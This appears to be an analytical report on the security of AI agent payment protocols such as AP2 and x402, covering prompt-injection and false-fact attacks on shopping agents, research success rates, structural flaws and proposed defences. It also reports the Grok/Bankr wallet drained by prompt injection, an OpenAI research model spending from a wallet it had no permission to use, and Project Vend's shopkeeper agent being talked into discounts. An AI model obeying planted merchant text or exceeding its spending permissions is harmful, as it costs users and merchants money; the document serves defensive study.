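If the shopper disputes the $140 jacket, AP2's mandates and receipts can show what the merchant offered, which terms were approved and whether the payment matched them. This should settle whether the shop changed the price. Assembling the evidence may take some work, because the bank may hold only the hash of the basket and would need the agent or the merchant to supply the checkout itself. Version 0.2 has no automatic way to request the checkout and doesn't specify how long anyone must keep it. It also doesn't specify who pays for a bad purchase or whether an approval counts as legal consent.

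A signed approval can be weaker evidence than it sounds. AP2 allows the signature to come from the user's own key or from the key of a trusted agent provider, the company that supplies the agent. A signature from the provider's key shows that the company vouched for the user's approval. If the user claims never to have seen the approval screen, the main evidence then comes from a company with an interest in the outcome.

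No signature can prove that the purchase was what the user wanted. The shopper asked for a good waterproof jacket, and the agent chose a particular product from a particular shop. The signatures would be valid even if that jacket leaked. How the agent chooses a product is outside AP2's scope, so the main check is whether the user notices a mistake on the approval screen.

| Safeguard | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
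|---|---|---|
| Signed requests from a registered agent | Identity: the request came from software with that agent's key | That the agent was following its user's wishes and not planted text |
| Fingerprint or face scan | Identity: an enrolled person unlocked the approval | That the person read and understood the terms |
| Merchant-signed checkout | Integrity: the merchant's key signed these terms, and nobody has changed them since | That the shop is honest or the product is any good |
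| Matching hashes in both mandates | Integrity: the payment belongs to this checkout | That the agent chose the right checkout |
| Limited payment token | Amount: the charge stayed under the cap | That the user chose the cap or wanted the product |
| Signed stablecoin transfer | Amount: the wallet's key authorised this sum to this address | Who controls the address, or whether a person approved the payment |
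| Closed mandate with the user present | Consent: the user, or a company vouching for the user, approved these exact terms | That the user would have approved with accurate information |
| Open mandate with the user away | Consent: the user, or a company vouching for the user, approved the limits, and the purchase fits them | That the user wanted this particular purchase |

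## How can a correctly signed purchase still be the wrong one?

AP2's signatures protect a purchase only after the agent has chosen a product, and the agent makes that choice partly from text the merchant wrote. A single false sentence in that text can therefore lead to a bad purchase with valid signatures.

Suppose a user asks for running shoes, signs limits that let an agent spend up to $120 at one shop, and leaves the agent to buy them. The shop stocks two suitable pairs within those limits, at $80 and $110. The description of the $110 pair includes a false claim that the shop no longer sells the cheaper one, so the agent buys the $110 pair. The user overpays by $30, even though the shop's signature on the checkout is genuine, the payment matches the checkout, and the records correctly show a purchase within the limits on shop and price.

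The false sentence contains no instruction, so it is closer to a shop assistant's lie than to prompt injection, which is how security researchers usually classify it. A human customer might believe the lie too, but could notice the $80 pair still on the shelf. A user who approves an agent's purchase sees the pair the agent picked and may never learn that it passed over another.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants' websites are for AI shoppers, also notes that mandates "do not show that the signed cart matched the person's request".

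### What ten trials can settle

*Whispers of Wealth* tested its own shopping system, built on AP2's pattern with four agents that all ran Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every run used the same request for a pair of outdoor basketball shoes. In ten runs with honest product descriptions, the shopping agent never put an irrelevant product first. In ten more runs, one description contained a planted instruction, and the agent ranked that product first every time. Six of those rankings clearly contradicted what the user had asked for.

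In a third set of ten runs, a dishonest user tried to see other people's stored data. The system disclosed another user's data in two runs, and the attack partly succeeded in three more. This attack is closer to a jailbreak than to indirect injection.

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of how often an attack works. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For 10 successes in 10 trials, it runs from about 69% to 100%. An attack that worked 69% of the time would still succeed every time in about one in 40 sets of ten trials. For 2 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so the data leak could be rare or happen more than half the time.

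The gap between no successes and ten is still too large to be due to chance, so the planted text changed the ranking. But the study used one model and one shopping request, and a product ranked first is not necessarily bought.

### Three attacks on AP2's sample agents

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, September 2026) reports a much larger test. The test used Google's sample software for version 0.2 of AP2, with unchanged code and 51 fictional customers. In all three attacks, the user is honest and the merchant supplies the hostile text.

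| The merchant's aim | What goes wrong | Model | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| See another customer's payment methods | The agent looks up the wrong account | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 (79–96%) |
| Alter the basket | The signed cart no longer matches what the shop displayed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 (42–69%) |
| Sell a dearer product | The agent believes a false claim about stock or about which product replaced another | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 (63–81%) |

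The first attack exposes a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not a full card number. That is a breach of privacy, but a thief couldn't use the label to buy anything.

The three rates do not show which attack is most dangerous, because the third was measured on a different model. The false claim worked 23.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three times as often on its successor.

The rates also come from a well-prepared attacker. Louck and colleagues rewrote the hostile text twice to make it more effective, keeping the model and scoring the same. The first attack's rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and the second's from 14% to 34% to 56%. A real fraudster could test wordings the same way because Google's sample software is public, but a merchant who tried only one would probably do much worse.

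A success also does not always mean a completed purchase, because for the false claim the researchers counted which product the agent recommended. The sample software they tested is designed for a user who is present and confirms the cart, so some users would have noticed the price and refused.

### False facts and seventeen Google models

Louck and colleagues tried the false claim on seventeen Google models, and it worked on all of them, at rates between 23.3% and 73.3%. The more capable models were no safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the more expensive product 61.9% of the time when it could give complete answers. It had at first appeared completely resistant because the test cut off its answers before they named a product.

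The researchers also tested two models from other companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted the claim in 41.1% of its trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Claude Opus 5 typically refused to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, checked the stock with the merchant, or suggested a third product. So a model can learn to treat a seller's statement as something to verify. Two outside models are too few to show how Google's models compare with the rest of the market.

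Louck and colleagues conclude that a company can't ensure resistance by choosing a certain vendor or paying more. One of their examples is weak. They present two models with the same price as having different outcomes, but the models leaked payment data in 95% and 85% of trials, and both rates are bad for a buyer. Their comparison of two Google models is better evidence, since Gemma 4 leaked the data in 5% of its 20 trials and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite leaked it in 95%. A company can evidently find a resistant model by testing several, but it has to test each new version again.

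False facts seem to work on some models that reject planted instructions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a planted instruction to favour a product in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%), but acted on a false fact with the same aim in 9 of 32 (28%). The two sets of scenarios differed, so this comparison is rough. Across 27 models from six organisations, false facts succeeded 71.8% of the time.

This is likely because developers train models to distrust commands in the pages they read, and a false fact isn't a command. An agent also can't distrust every fact a seller gives, because it relies on the seller for information such as whether the shoes are in stock.

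These rates are far above the 1.6% that Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang measured with planted text from real web pages. The difference is probably because Louck and colleagues wrote their text to fit the purchase, as a merchant who stood to gain from it would.

The weakness isn't specific to AP2. Louck and colleagues repeated the test on uAgents and CoralOS, two unrelated systems for coordinating agents. The false claim made the agent switch to the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials on uAgents and 29 of 30 on CoralOS. Without the claim, the agent never switched in 30 trials on either system.

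They also tested Google's consumer assistant with its ordinary protections in place. When they pasted the false sentence into the chat, the assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same sentence from a web page, it recommended the more expensive one in all twelve. Weaker wordings changed the recommendation in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, and a page without any false claim never did. Apparently the protection covered what users typed but not what the assistant read for them, though the latter matters more in shopping. The samples were small, and the assistant only gave advice and did not pay for anything.

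### How serious are AP2's 48 threats?

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, published in August 2026, took a broader approach. They went through an AP2 purchase from setup to record-keeping and listed 48 ways in which it could go wrong. They sorted these into five families:

- manipulation of what the agent reads or of the mandate's contents
- actions attributed to the wrong person or company
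- untrustworthy software, or directories that lead to the wrong service
- approvals that somebody can reuse or apply to a different transaction
- missing evidence about who did what

They then gave each threat a severity score from 0 to 10:

score = 0.97 × (C + A) ÷ 2

C is a standard score for how easily an attacker can exploit a software flaw and how much harm it does. A is the sum of ten factors that make an agent riskier, such as acting alone or using tools, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The multiplier is 0.97 because the attacks have been demonstrated but have not occurred in real use. For merchant text that corrupts what an agent reads before anyone signs, C is 8.3 and A is 6.5, which gives a score of 7.2.

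The researchers rated eight of the 48 threats high in at least one of the five system designs they considered. The high band starts at 7.0, so the 7.2 in this example is barely inside it. They also scored the threats as if the systems had no defences. When eight outside raters scored a sample of the threats, 111 of their 120 ratings (92.5%) fell in the same severity band as the original. This suggests the method is consistent, but it isn't evidence of how likely the attacks are.

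Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 system to attack, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight high-risk threats on it in five scenarios. Each scenario depends on choices that a developer might make or avoid. In one, a merchant obtains payment tokens that belong to a rival's customers because a shared payment provider doesn't keep its clients' records apart. In another, a fraudster with a stolen card falsifies the risk information sent with a payment and so avoids an extra identity check. The demonstrations show that these attacks are possible on a system with the necessary weaknesses, but it is unknown how many companies will build one.

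In the scenario closest to the shoe purchase, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. The merchant's terms lead the agent to draft a mandate that allows $80, supposedly to leave room at checkout. The user accepts the explanation and approves the mandate, and the merchant later charges $80 for the same camera.

Enforcing the limit perfectly would not help in the camera example because the limit itself is wrong, whereas in the shoe example the limit was right and the agent spent too much of it. Aviv and colleagues propose that the approval screen should show the exact maximum and block signing if that maximum exceeds the user's original limit. Ordinary code can do this, as long as it takes the original limit directly from the user and not from the agent's summary.

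### Flaws that no better model would fix

Some attacks on AI agents that make payments exploit the software around the model rather than persuading the model itself, so they work whichever model is used. Louck calls these structural attacks in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (July 2026), which lists 33 such flaws: 14 in AP2's sample code, 11 in CoralOS and 8 in uAgents. One of the 33 is a combination of three others, so only 32 are distinct.

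In AP2's sample code, for example, two requests that arrive at the same moment may both redeem the same payment token. Another flaw is that the company supplying the card checks the mandate but not who presents it. Banks and online shops have dealt with mistakes like these for decades, and programmers know how to correct them.

Three of AP2's 14 flaws occur only in the Python version of the sample, and eight occur in both that version and a second one. A company that writes its own software can avoid all eleven. The other three are gaps in the protocol's design, so each company has to add its own checks until Google changes the specification.

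Louck reports a 100% success rate in every live test that measured one, but some of the flaws depend on timing. When two copies of a payment program ran side by side under ordinary conditions, they spent the same money twice in 30% to 57% of trials. The rate reached 100% only when the requests were perfectly synchronized, which an attacker would have to arrange.

The two kinds of attack can also overlap. One of the 33 flaws lets a dishonest directory send agents a false description of a payment service. The description always reached the agent, but how often the agent acted on it ranged from 0% to 100% across eight models. Signing the directory's entries would stop a forged entry, whereas a better model would only make the agent less likely to act on it.

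### Unpaid service and unserved payers on x402

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports similar faults in x402, Coinbase's protocol for small stablecoin payments. The researchers made more than 25,000 payment requests, mostly on private copies of a blockchain and a public test network, and also checked four live services.

Most of the attacks are possible because a web server responds in a fraction of a second, while a blockchain payment takes longer to become final and may still fail. A server that delivers before the payment is final can end up unpaid, but waiting delays every customer.

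| Weakness | Who loses | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| The server delivers before the payment is final | Seller | The payment then failed in up to 5.18% of cases |
| The server accepts one payment repeatedly | Seller | One payment bought the same service 248 times |
| A stranger can submit the payment first | Payer | The money moved, but the server refused the service |
| Web caches store paid content | Seller | People who had not paid could get the content |
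| Sellers can manipulate a directory of services | Payer and honest sellers | One specially written entry attracted 71.8% of the agents' choices |

Only the last weakness works by influencing the agent's choice, much like the false claim about shoes. The first four are ordinary engineering problems. Li and colleagues recommend that servers record each payment before delivering anything, tie it to a single item, and tell caches not to store paid content.

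*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) tested 15 of the major companies that check and submit x402 payments for sellers, and found 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Two separate teams have found serious faults in x402 systems within a few months of each other, so such faults are probably common.

*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 26,653 authorisations for real payments in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, on Coinbase's blockchain network Base. Nearly all of them appear to have come through x402. In 98.7% of cases, anyone with a copy of the signed authorisation could have submitted it.

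The signature fixes the recipient and the amount, so a stranger can only send the agreed sum to the agreed seller. The harm arises because the signature doesn't specify who may submit the payment and usually doesn't specify the order, so a seller may be unable to tell which of two purchases at the same price it covers.

You et al. propose a fix called Mandatelock. It adds a fingerprint of the order to the signed payment and sends the money through a small program on the blockchain, which accepts the payment only from the company named in the user's mandate. It rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests. But an ordinary wallet then shows the program's address as the payee instead of the shop's. To check where the money is going, a user would need a wallet that can also show the mandate.

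*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) proposes a related repair, CLOSURE, which limits what a wallet's signature can authorise no matter how someone has manipulated the agent. Such repairs make the payment follow the mandate more closely, but they don't help a user if someone deceived the agent before the mandate existed. You et al. explicitly leave that problem to others.

### What A-VIP blocks and what it can only flag

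Louck, Dvir and Stulman designed A-VIP, a defence for AP2 against their own three attacks. It checks whether each step stays within what the user authorised, without trying to judge whether a merchant's text is honest.

A-VIP counters the first attack by preventing the agent from naming a customer. When the agent asks for a payment method, the provider identifies the customer from the login session and returns a single-use token valid only for this cart and this merchant. The provider could stop the leak more simply by refusing to look up anyone but the logged-in customer, but the token also protects against reuse elsewhere.

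A-VIP counters the second by recording what the shop displayed and comparing the signed cart with that record. It rejects a cart that contains an item the shop did not show, a changed price, a different payee or a total that doesn't add up. Taxes and delivery charges can pass as separate lines if the shop displayed them or the user authorised them. In the researchers' tests, these comparisons stopped the first two attacks without blocking any legitimate purchases.

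The same comparisons rejected none of the 68 carts that the false claim had produced, which was correct because each cart contained a real product at its real price. The false claim had affected only the choice between two accurate listings.

For this third attack, A-VIP therefore requires the user to confirm the extra cost whenever the agent has picked a product more expensive than the cheapest one that meets the request. The rule necessarily flagged all 68 carts, since each contained such a product. It also flagged all 16 legitimate requests in which the more expensive product was the right choice and the user had not stated a budget. People who see that many needless questions may start approving them without reading.

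A-VIP does not ask the user to confirm when the user has stated a budget, and none of the eight legitimate requests with a budget led to a question. Louck and colleagues' rule implies that a budget reduces protection, although they write that it only removes the extra questions. In the shoe example, the user has allowed $120, so the agent can switch from the $80 pair to the $110 pair without asking, and the merchant has $40 of room above the cheaper pair.

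The rule also cannot detect a bad product that happens to be the cheapest, or an accessory that the merchant has bundled into a single listing. And somebody has to decide which products "meet the request", which is easy for a particular shoe in size 9 but hard for "something comfortable for long walks".

A-VIP also has a scanner that reads merchants' text, but only as a second line of defence. Language models that could see the scanner's verdicts and try again got 79% of the basket-altering instructions past it. The comparisons with the displayed prices aren't vulnerable to this, because rewording an instruction doesn't change the prices.

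### Would stricter limits be enough?

One defense of AP2 is that the user's limits are meant to cap the damage a manipulated agent can do. They did so in the shoe example, where the user was willing to spend $120 and spent $110.

This is a fair defence of the protocol, but most people treat a budget as an upper limit and still expect good value within it. A merchant who could push every purchase towards that limit would earn a lot from many small overcharges.

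The limits also work only if they are set. Google's sample software for purchases where the user is present sets none, and AP2's code enforces nothing when the list of limits is empty. The user's approval of the final cart is then the main protection. The sample for purchases where the user is absent does limit the amount and the allowed payees.

Louck and colleagues checked how well those two limits would have stopped manipulated purchases from their tests with 27 models:

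| Manipulation | Cases | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment sent to another company | 634 | The list of payees blocks all of them |
| Price raised above the one displayed | 534 | A cap at the displayed price blocks all of them |
| Dearer product promoted | 567 | A tight cap blocks all of them, but a generous one does not |
| Extra item added at the same total | 597 | The cap blocks none of them, because the total hasn't changed |

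A user who caps the shoes at $80, or lists only the $80 pair as acceptable, is safe from the false claim. If the shop really has run out, the agent buys nothing and the user has to decide again. That is a minor nuisance for running shoes, but it may defeat the purpose of using an agent for concert tickets that sell out in minutes. A strict limit also requires the user to know the right product and price in advance, and finding those is much of the reason people want a shopping agent.

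The structural flaws have a better fix. Louck built a filter called PCAT that sits between agents and the services they use. It checks signatures and callers' identities, and it handles payments one at a time so that nobody can spend the same money twice. Among flaws whose traffic passes through the filter, it stopped every attack in four of the five structural classes. For the fifth, secrets exposed in places such as web addresses and logs, it can only warn. It blocked none of 10,000 harmless requests.

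Two of PCAT's checks depend on other companies. Directories have to start signing their entries, and there must be a way to look up who owns a payment address. PCAT is also not designed to stop false product claims. Even if a platform ran it together with A-VIP, the false stock claim within a generous budget would still get through.

### How companies have responded

Google accepted the leak of payment methods as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it. When Louck and colleagues wrote their paper, the usual 90-day disclosure period had passed, the fix was waiting on a change elsewhere, and the attack still worked on the current sample code. The moderate rating seems reasonable for sample code that reveals card labels, but the leak would be more serious if a company copied that code into a live service.

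The researchers reported the false-claim attack separately, and Google was still reviewing it. This attack is harder to classify as a bug because the payment software worked as its designers intended. Louck and colleagues argue that a decision not to fix it would at least make clear that Google accepts the risk. Companies that adopt AP2 would then know they need their own protection.

The other platforms have made limited progress. CoralOS had fixed only one of its eleven flaws by its next version. Li and colleagues privately reported their findings to Coinbase, including the problems with its directory and with payments that aren't tied to a particular item. The researchers who found the 31 vulnerabilities in x402 payment services also informed the services' maintainers.

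### Has anyone actually lost money?

The attacks on AP2 described here all ran on test systems with invented users, so none took money from a real customer. The lack of real losses is weak evidence that AP2 is safe. Aviv and colleagues couldn't find a complete public system in August 2026, so thieves may have had none to attack. Small losses may also go unnoticed once people use AP2, because somebody who pays $110 for shoes that fit has little reason to complain, and the bank sees a valid purchase.

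The clearest confirmed theft from a paying AI agent happened through Bankr, a service that lets people trade and transfer cryptocurrency by writing ordinary posts on X. It did not involve AP2 or x402. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for each X account that uses it, including that of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2026 an attacker manipulated Grok and Bankr's own agent into sending away 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

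That entry is AI-generated, but the company involved also confirmed the loss. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered the wallet and Grok's X account alone controlled it. About 80% of the money came back, and the rest was in dispute.

The theft follows the same pattern as the shoe purchase. The order to pay came from the account entitled to give it, so it would have passed a check of the sender's identity. The problem was Grok's reason for giving the order. The loss was much larger than in the shoe purchase because the transfer could empty the wallet. A spending cap or a list of approved recipients, enforced by ordinary code, would have limited the loss.

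Bankr had a second incident on 19 May, when an attacker got into 14 user wallets. *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* puts the loss at about $150,000. The company paused transactions and promised to reimburse everyone affected, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*.

The cause of this second theft is less certain. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reports that Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's agent. But Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets because the attacker might have the seed phrase, the secret from which a wallet's keys are derived. A thief with that secret can move the money directly, without tricking an AI. Yu also identified three addresses linked to the attacker that held $440,000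 in total, though Bankr's users may have lost a different amount.

A more recent case sounds similar but had no attacker. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app. The model needed tokens to pay fees on a test network, failed to get free ones, and used a wallet it had no permission to spend from. Grigera Naón (2026) notes in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the tokens had little real-world value. Still, the case shows that an agent with access to a wallet may misuse it even when nobody has given it false information.

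## What new fraud do merchants face?

A merchant can lose money even if the payment system has no flaws, because a customer may talk the merchant's AI into a bad deal. Anthropic documented this in an experiment called Project Vend.

### Anthropic's AI shopkeeper

In early 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging service. The safety company Andon Labs restocked the shop.

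Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees, and many tried to make it misbehave. Anthropic reports that they persuaded it to give out many discount codes and some free items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also priced metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost. When an employee asked why it gave a 25% staff discount if 99% of its customers were staff, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but its training to refuse dangerous requests evidently did little to help it refuse friendly requests for discounts.

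The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect a customer's money before ordering. It had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and a human had to check its purchases. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, although Anthropic notes that employees had begun to tire of pressing it for deals.

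Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, named Seymour Cash, to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and so shared many of its weaknesses.

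Some of the remaining failures involved promises. The two agents were ready to agree months in advance on a price for a large onion purchase, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the manager, and Claudius eventually declared a member of staff the shop's chief executive. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, the reporters also found ways to get free goods.

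Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of full-size shops and cafés. The company's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, now doubts that humans could run the vending machine much better. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, which was buying supplies for the event. One journalist used Claude to forge a letter on hotel stationery that named senior colleagues, but Vendo rejected it. However, Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and rushed to order everything the night before the event.

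Vendo's refusal is encouraging after Claudius's trouble with the imaginary vote, but it was a test with only one forged letter. Project Vend also doesn't measure fraud against ordinary shops, because its customers were unusually persistent and Anthropic deliberately added no special defences. It does show that an agent can become competent at serving honest customers and still be easy to defraud.

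### When must a company honour what its chatbot says?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline did not allow claims after booking. Air Canada refused to pay and argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, as CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports.

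Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result in May 2026. A cosmetic-treatment company's chatbot had falsely told visitors that its two managing directors were medical specialists. The court held that the answers were the company's own conduct, even though nobody at the company had controlled each one. In the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court noted that the company easily stopped the false answers after a complaint by adding an instruction and a keyword filter. It could therefore have done so before launch. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

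DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports signs that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable (liable even if they weren't careless) for what chatbots on their own websites say. The Canadian ruling supports this less than the German one does, because it depended on a lack of reasonable care. The law firm found no similar US decision as of June 2026. A California law passed in 2025 already bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously, though they may still argue that the other side was partly at fault.

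Neither ruling helps a customer who tricks a chatbot. Moffatt had asked an honest question and relied on the answer, and a claim for negligent misrepresentation requires such reliance. A customer who spends an hour coaxing a bot into offering a 90% discount would struggle to argue that they reasonably believed the offer. The Hamm court expressly left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with slanted questions.

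In January 2026 China's Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim based on a chatbot's promise. The user had asked a general AI app about a university and received false information about its campus. The app then promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that the user sue. According to Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that an AI's statement does not express its provider's intention and so does not bind the provider. A shop should be wary of relying on this case, because the promise had nothing to do with goods that the provider sold. A shop that lets a bot quote prices has a much weaker argument that the quotes do not bind it.

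A merchant may have to honour a chatbot's mistaken offer to protect its reputation, even without a binding contract. In 2026 a BMW dealer in Toronto withdrew an offer of C$27,162.79 for a customer's used car, saying a chatbot had made it by mistake, and offered C$20,000 instead. The customer said he hadn't known he was dealing with an AI. UCDA, a car dealers' association, thinks there was no enforceable contract, because the customer had made a counteroffer instead of accepting. The dealer honoured the original offer after press attention, according to Carscoops.

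### Two scenarios with gift cards and returns

In early 2026 Unit 42 used language models to help draft two scenarios of how criminals might use planted instructions against retailers. Neither scenario describes a real theft.

In the first scenario, a coupon site makes a customer's shopping agent add a $100 gift card for the attacker to the basket. The customer approves the total without noticing the card, then later sees the charge and disputes it. Thieves like gift cards because they can spend or resell them before anyone complains. This works only if the approval screen hides what is in the basket. A screen that lists every item from the merchant's signed checkout would show the gift card to any customer who reads it. A shop could also wait a day before sending gift cards bought by agents.

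In the second scenario, text planted in a product listing leads an agent to obtain a refund for an item nobody returned. Unit 42 imagines criminals making 10,000 such claims in an hour and emptying a retailer's cash reserves. This could happen only if the retailer's refund system accepted the agent's statement that a parcel was on its way. The planted text can't trigger a refund if ordinary code withholds the money until the delivery company scans the parcel.

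Gift card and returns fraud are old and common, as one of the article's authors saw during more than five years on a large retailer's security team. The article also mentions that customers have already committed returns fraud by sending shops AI-generated photographs of damage.

### Photographs of damage that never happened

A customer who claims that a vase arrived broken usually has to send a photograph. Many shops then refund cheap items without asking for them back, because the postage and handling would cost more than the item is worth. A 10-word prompt can now produce a convincing picture of broken glass, according to Practical Ecommerce. Dishonest customers can use such a picture to get a refund without breaking the vase. Shops can use an image search to catch pictures copied from the internet, but a generated picture has no original to find.

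In early 2026, the bedding company Boll & Branch received photographs of supposedly torn sheets. The rip didn't match the way cotton frays, and one picture still carried an AI watermark. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026) reports that the company then found a handful of similar images in other recent complaints. In China, a buyer used AI-generated videos of dead crabs to get a refund of 195 yuan, about $27. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security (2025), the seller noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs differed between two videos. Police confirmed that the footage was AI-generated, and they detained the buyer, Dataconomy (2025) reports.

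Those fraudsters were careless, and shops may never notice more careful ones. Still, the reports come from several countries. OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage, describes false claims on the second-hand marketplace Vinted and at the retailers Amazon and Fnac. Another, OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used for E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2025), describes Chinese platforms tightening their rules after customers abused a policy of refunds without returns.

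Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how common this fraud is. The most widely quoted numbers come from Forter, which sells fraud detection to retailers and so benefits when they worry about fraud. Its chief executive told *Wired* that refund claims with AI-doctored images rose by more than 15% worldwide during 2025. Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* gives a different Forter figure from 2026, a 15% rise in returns abuse of all kinds in six months. The size of the problem in either case depends on the starting number. Forter also reports that more than 80% of fraud attacks on retailers use AI, but that can mean anything from a fake photograph to a better-written email.

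*AI-powered refund abuse and dispute fraud* (2026), by Ravelin, another seller of fraud detection, reports that 65% of consumers think AI has made false refund claims easier. That figure doesn't measure how many people have tried to make one. Practical Ecommerce's writer had seen no credible data on the extent of the problem in the United States.

Forter's most useful evidence is a single case, an $800,000 fraud ring that it stopped. The ring bought cheap goods from home and fashion retailers, generated pictures of them broken, and collected instant refunds while keeping the goods. If the average refund was $40, the ring would have made 20,000 claims, each too small for most shops to investigate.

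### Why an honest agent looks like a thief

Before a shop accepts an online order, fraud-scoring software usually estimates how likely the order is to be fraudulent. Developers train the software on past orders, treating those that ended in a chargeback for fraud as examples of fraud. The software then looks for similar combinations of signals in new orders. These signals include whether the device has bought from the shop before, whether the delivery address matches the card's billing address, and whether someone has just tried several other cards from the same connection.

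Behaviour on the page also affects an order's fraud score. People move the mouse in uneven curves, hesitate between sizes and mistype their postcodes. A program that tests stolen cards tends to go straight to the checkout and fill in the whole form at once. The shop approves orders with low scores, refuses those with high ones, and may have a person review the rest or ask the bank to verify the cardholder.

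An honest customer's agent can resemble a card-testing program because it may fill in the form instantly, from a data centre, on a device the shop has never seen. A thief who uses a popular agent with a stolen card can resemble an honest customer, since both orders arrive from the same company's computers through the same browser software. The shop never sees the thief's hesitation or unfamiliar laptop, which might once have revealed the fraud. Agents that run on the customer's own computer keep more of the device history, but they still change the behaviour the shop sees on the page.

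When should a shop refuse? Let *p* be the probability that an order is fraudulent, *M* the profit on an honest order and *L* the loss on a fraudulent one. Accepting pays on average if

(1 − *p*) × *M* > *p* × *L*, or *p* < *M* ÷ (*M* + *L*).

Suppose a $140 jacket costs the shop $90. An honest sale earns $50. If the order is fraudulent and the shop bears the loss, it loses the $90 jacket and perhaps a $20 dispute fee, or $110. The shop should therefore accept any order with a probability of fraud below 50 ÷ 160, or about 31%. (Real shops are stricter, partly because card networks penalise merchants with too many chargebacks.)

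Suppose the shop receives 100,000 jacket orders, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Its software flags orders where the form is filled in instantly and the mouse doesn't move. This catches 200 of the fraudulent orders. Before shopping agents existed, it flagged only one in 1,000 honest orders. Assume that the shop refuses every flagged order, and that the new agent orders are all honest and all flagged.

| | No agents | Agents place one order in 6,150 | Agents place 5% of honest orders |
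|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent orders refused | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Honest orders refused | 99 | 115 | 5,044 |
| Share of refused orders that are fraudulent | 67% | 63% | 3.8% |
| Fraud losses avoided | $22,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Profit lost on honest orders | $4,950 | $5,750 | $252,200 |

The middle column uses the share of orders that agents placed on Black Friday. At that share, blocking everything that looks automated still makes sense for this shop, which helps explain why so many merchants do it. Blocking stops being profitable once agents place about one order in 300, roughly 20 times the Black Friday share. But that share includes only completed orders, so if shops' filters blocked many others, demand for agent shopping is already higher than it appears.

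At 5%, the old rule would cost the shop more than eleven times what it saved. The shop would do better to accept all the flagged orders. This would be true even if the number of fraudulent ones rose tenfold to 2,000, because they would still make up only 28% of the flagged orders.

These figures assume that refused customers buy nothing. If half of them came back and ordered the jacket themselves, the loss at 5% would fall to about $126,000, still far more than the fraud avoided. But some may never return, and the shop would lose their later purchases too.

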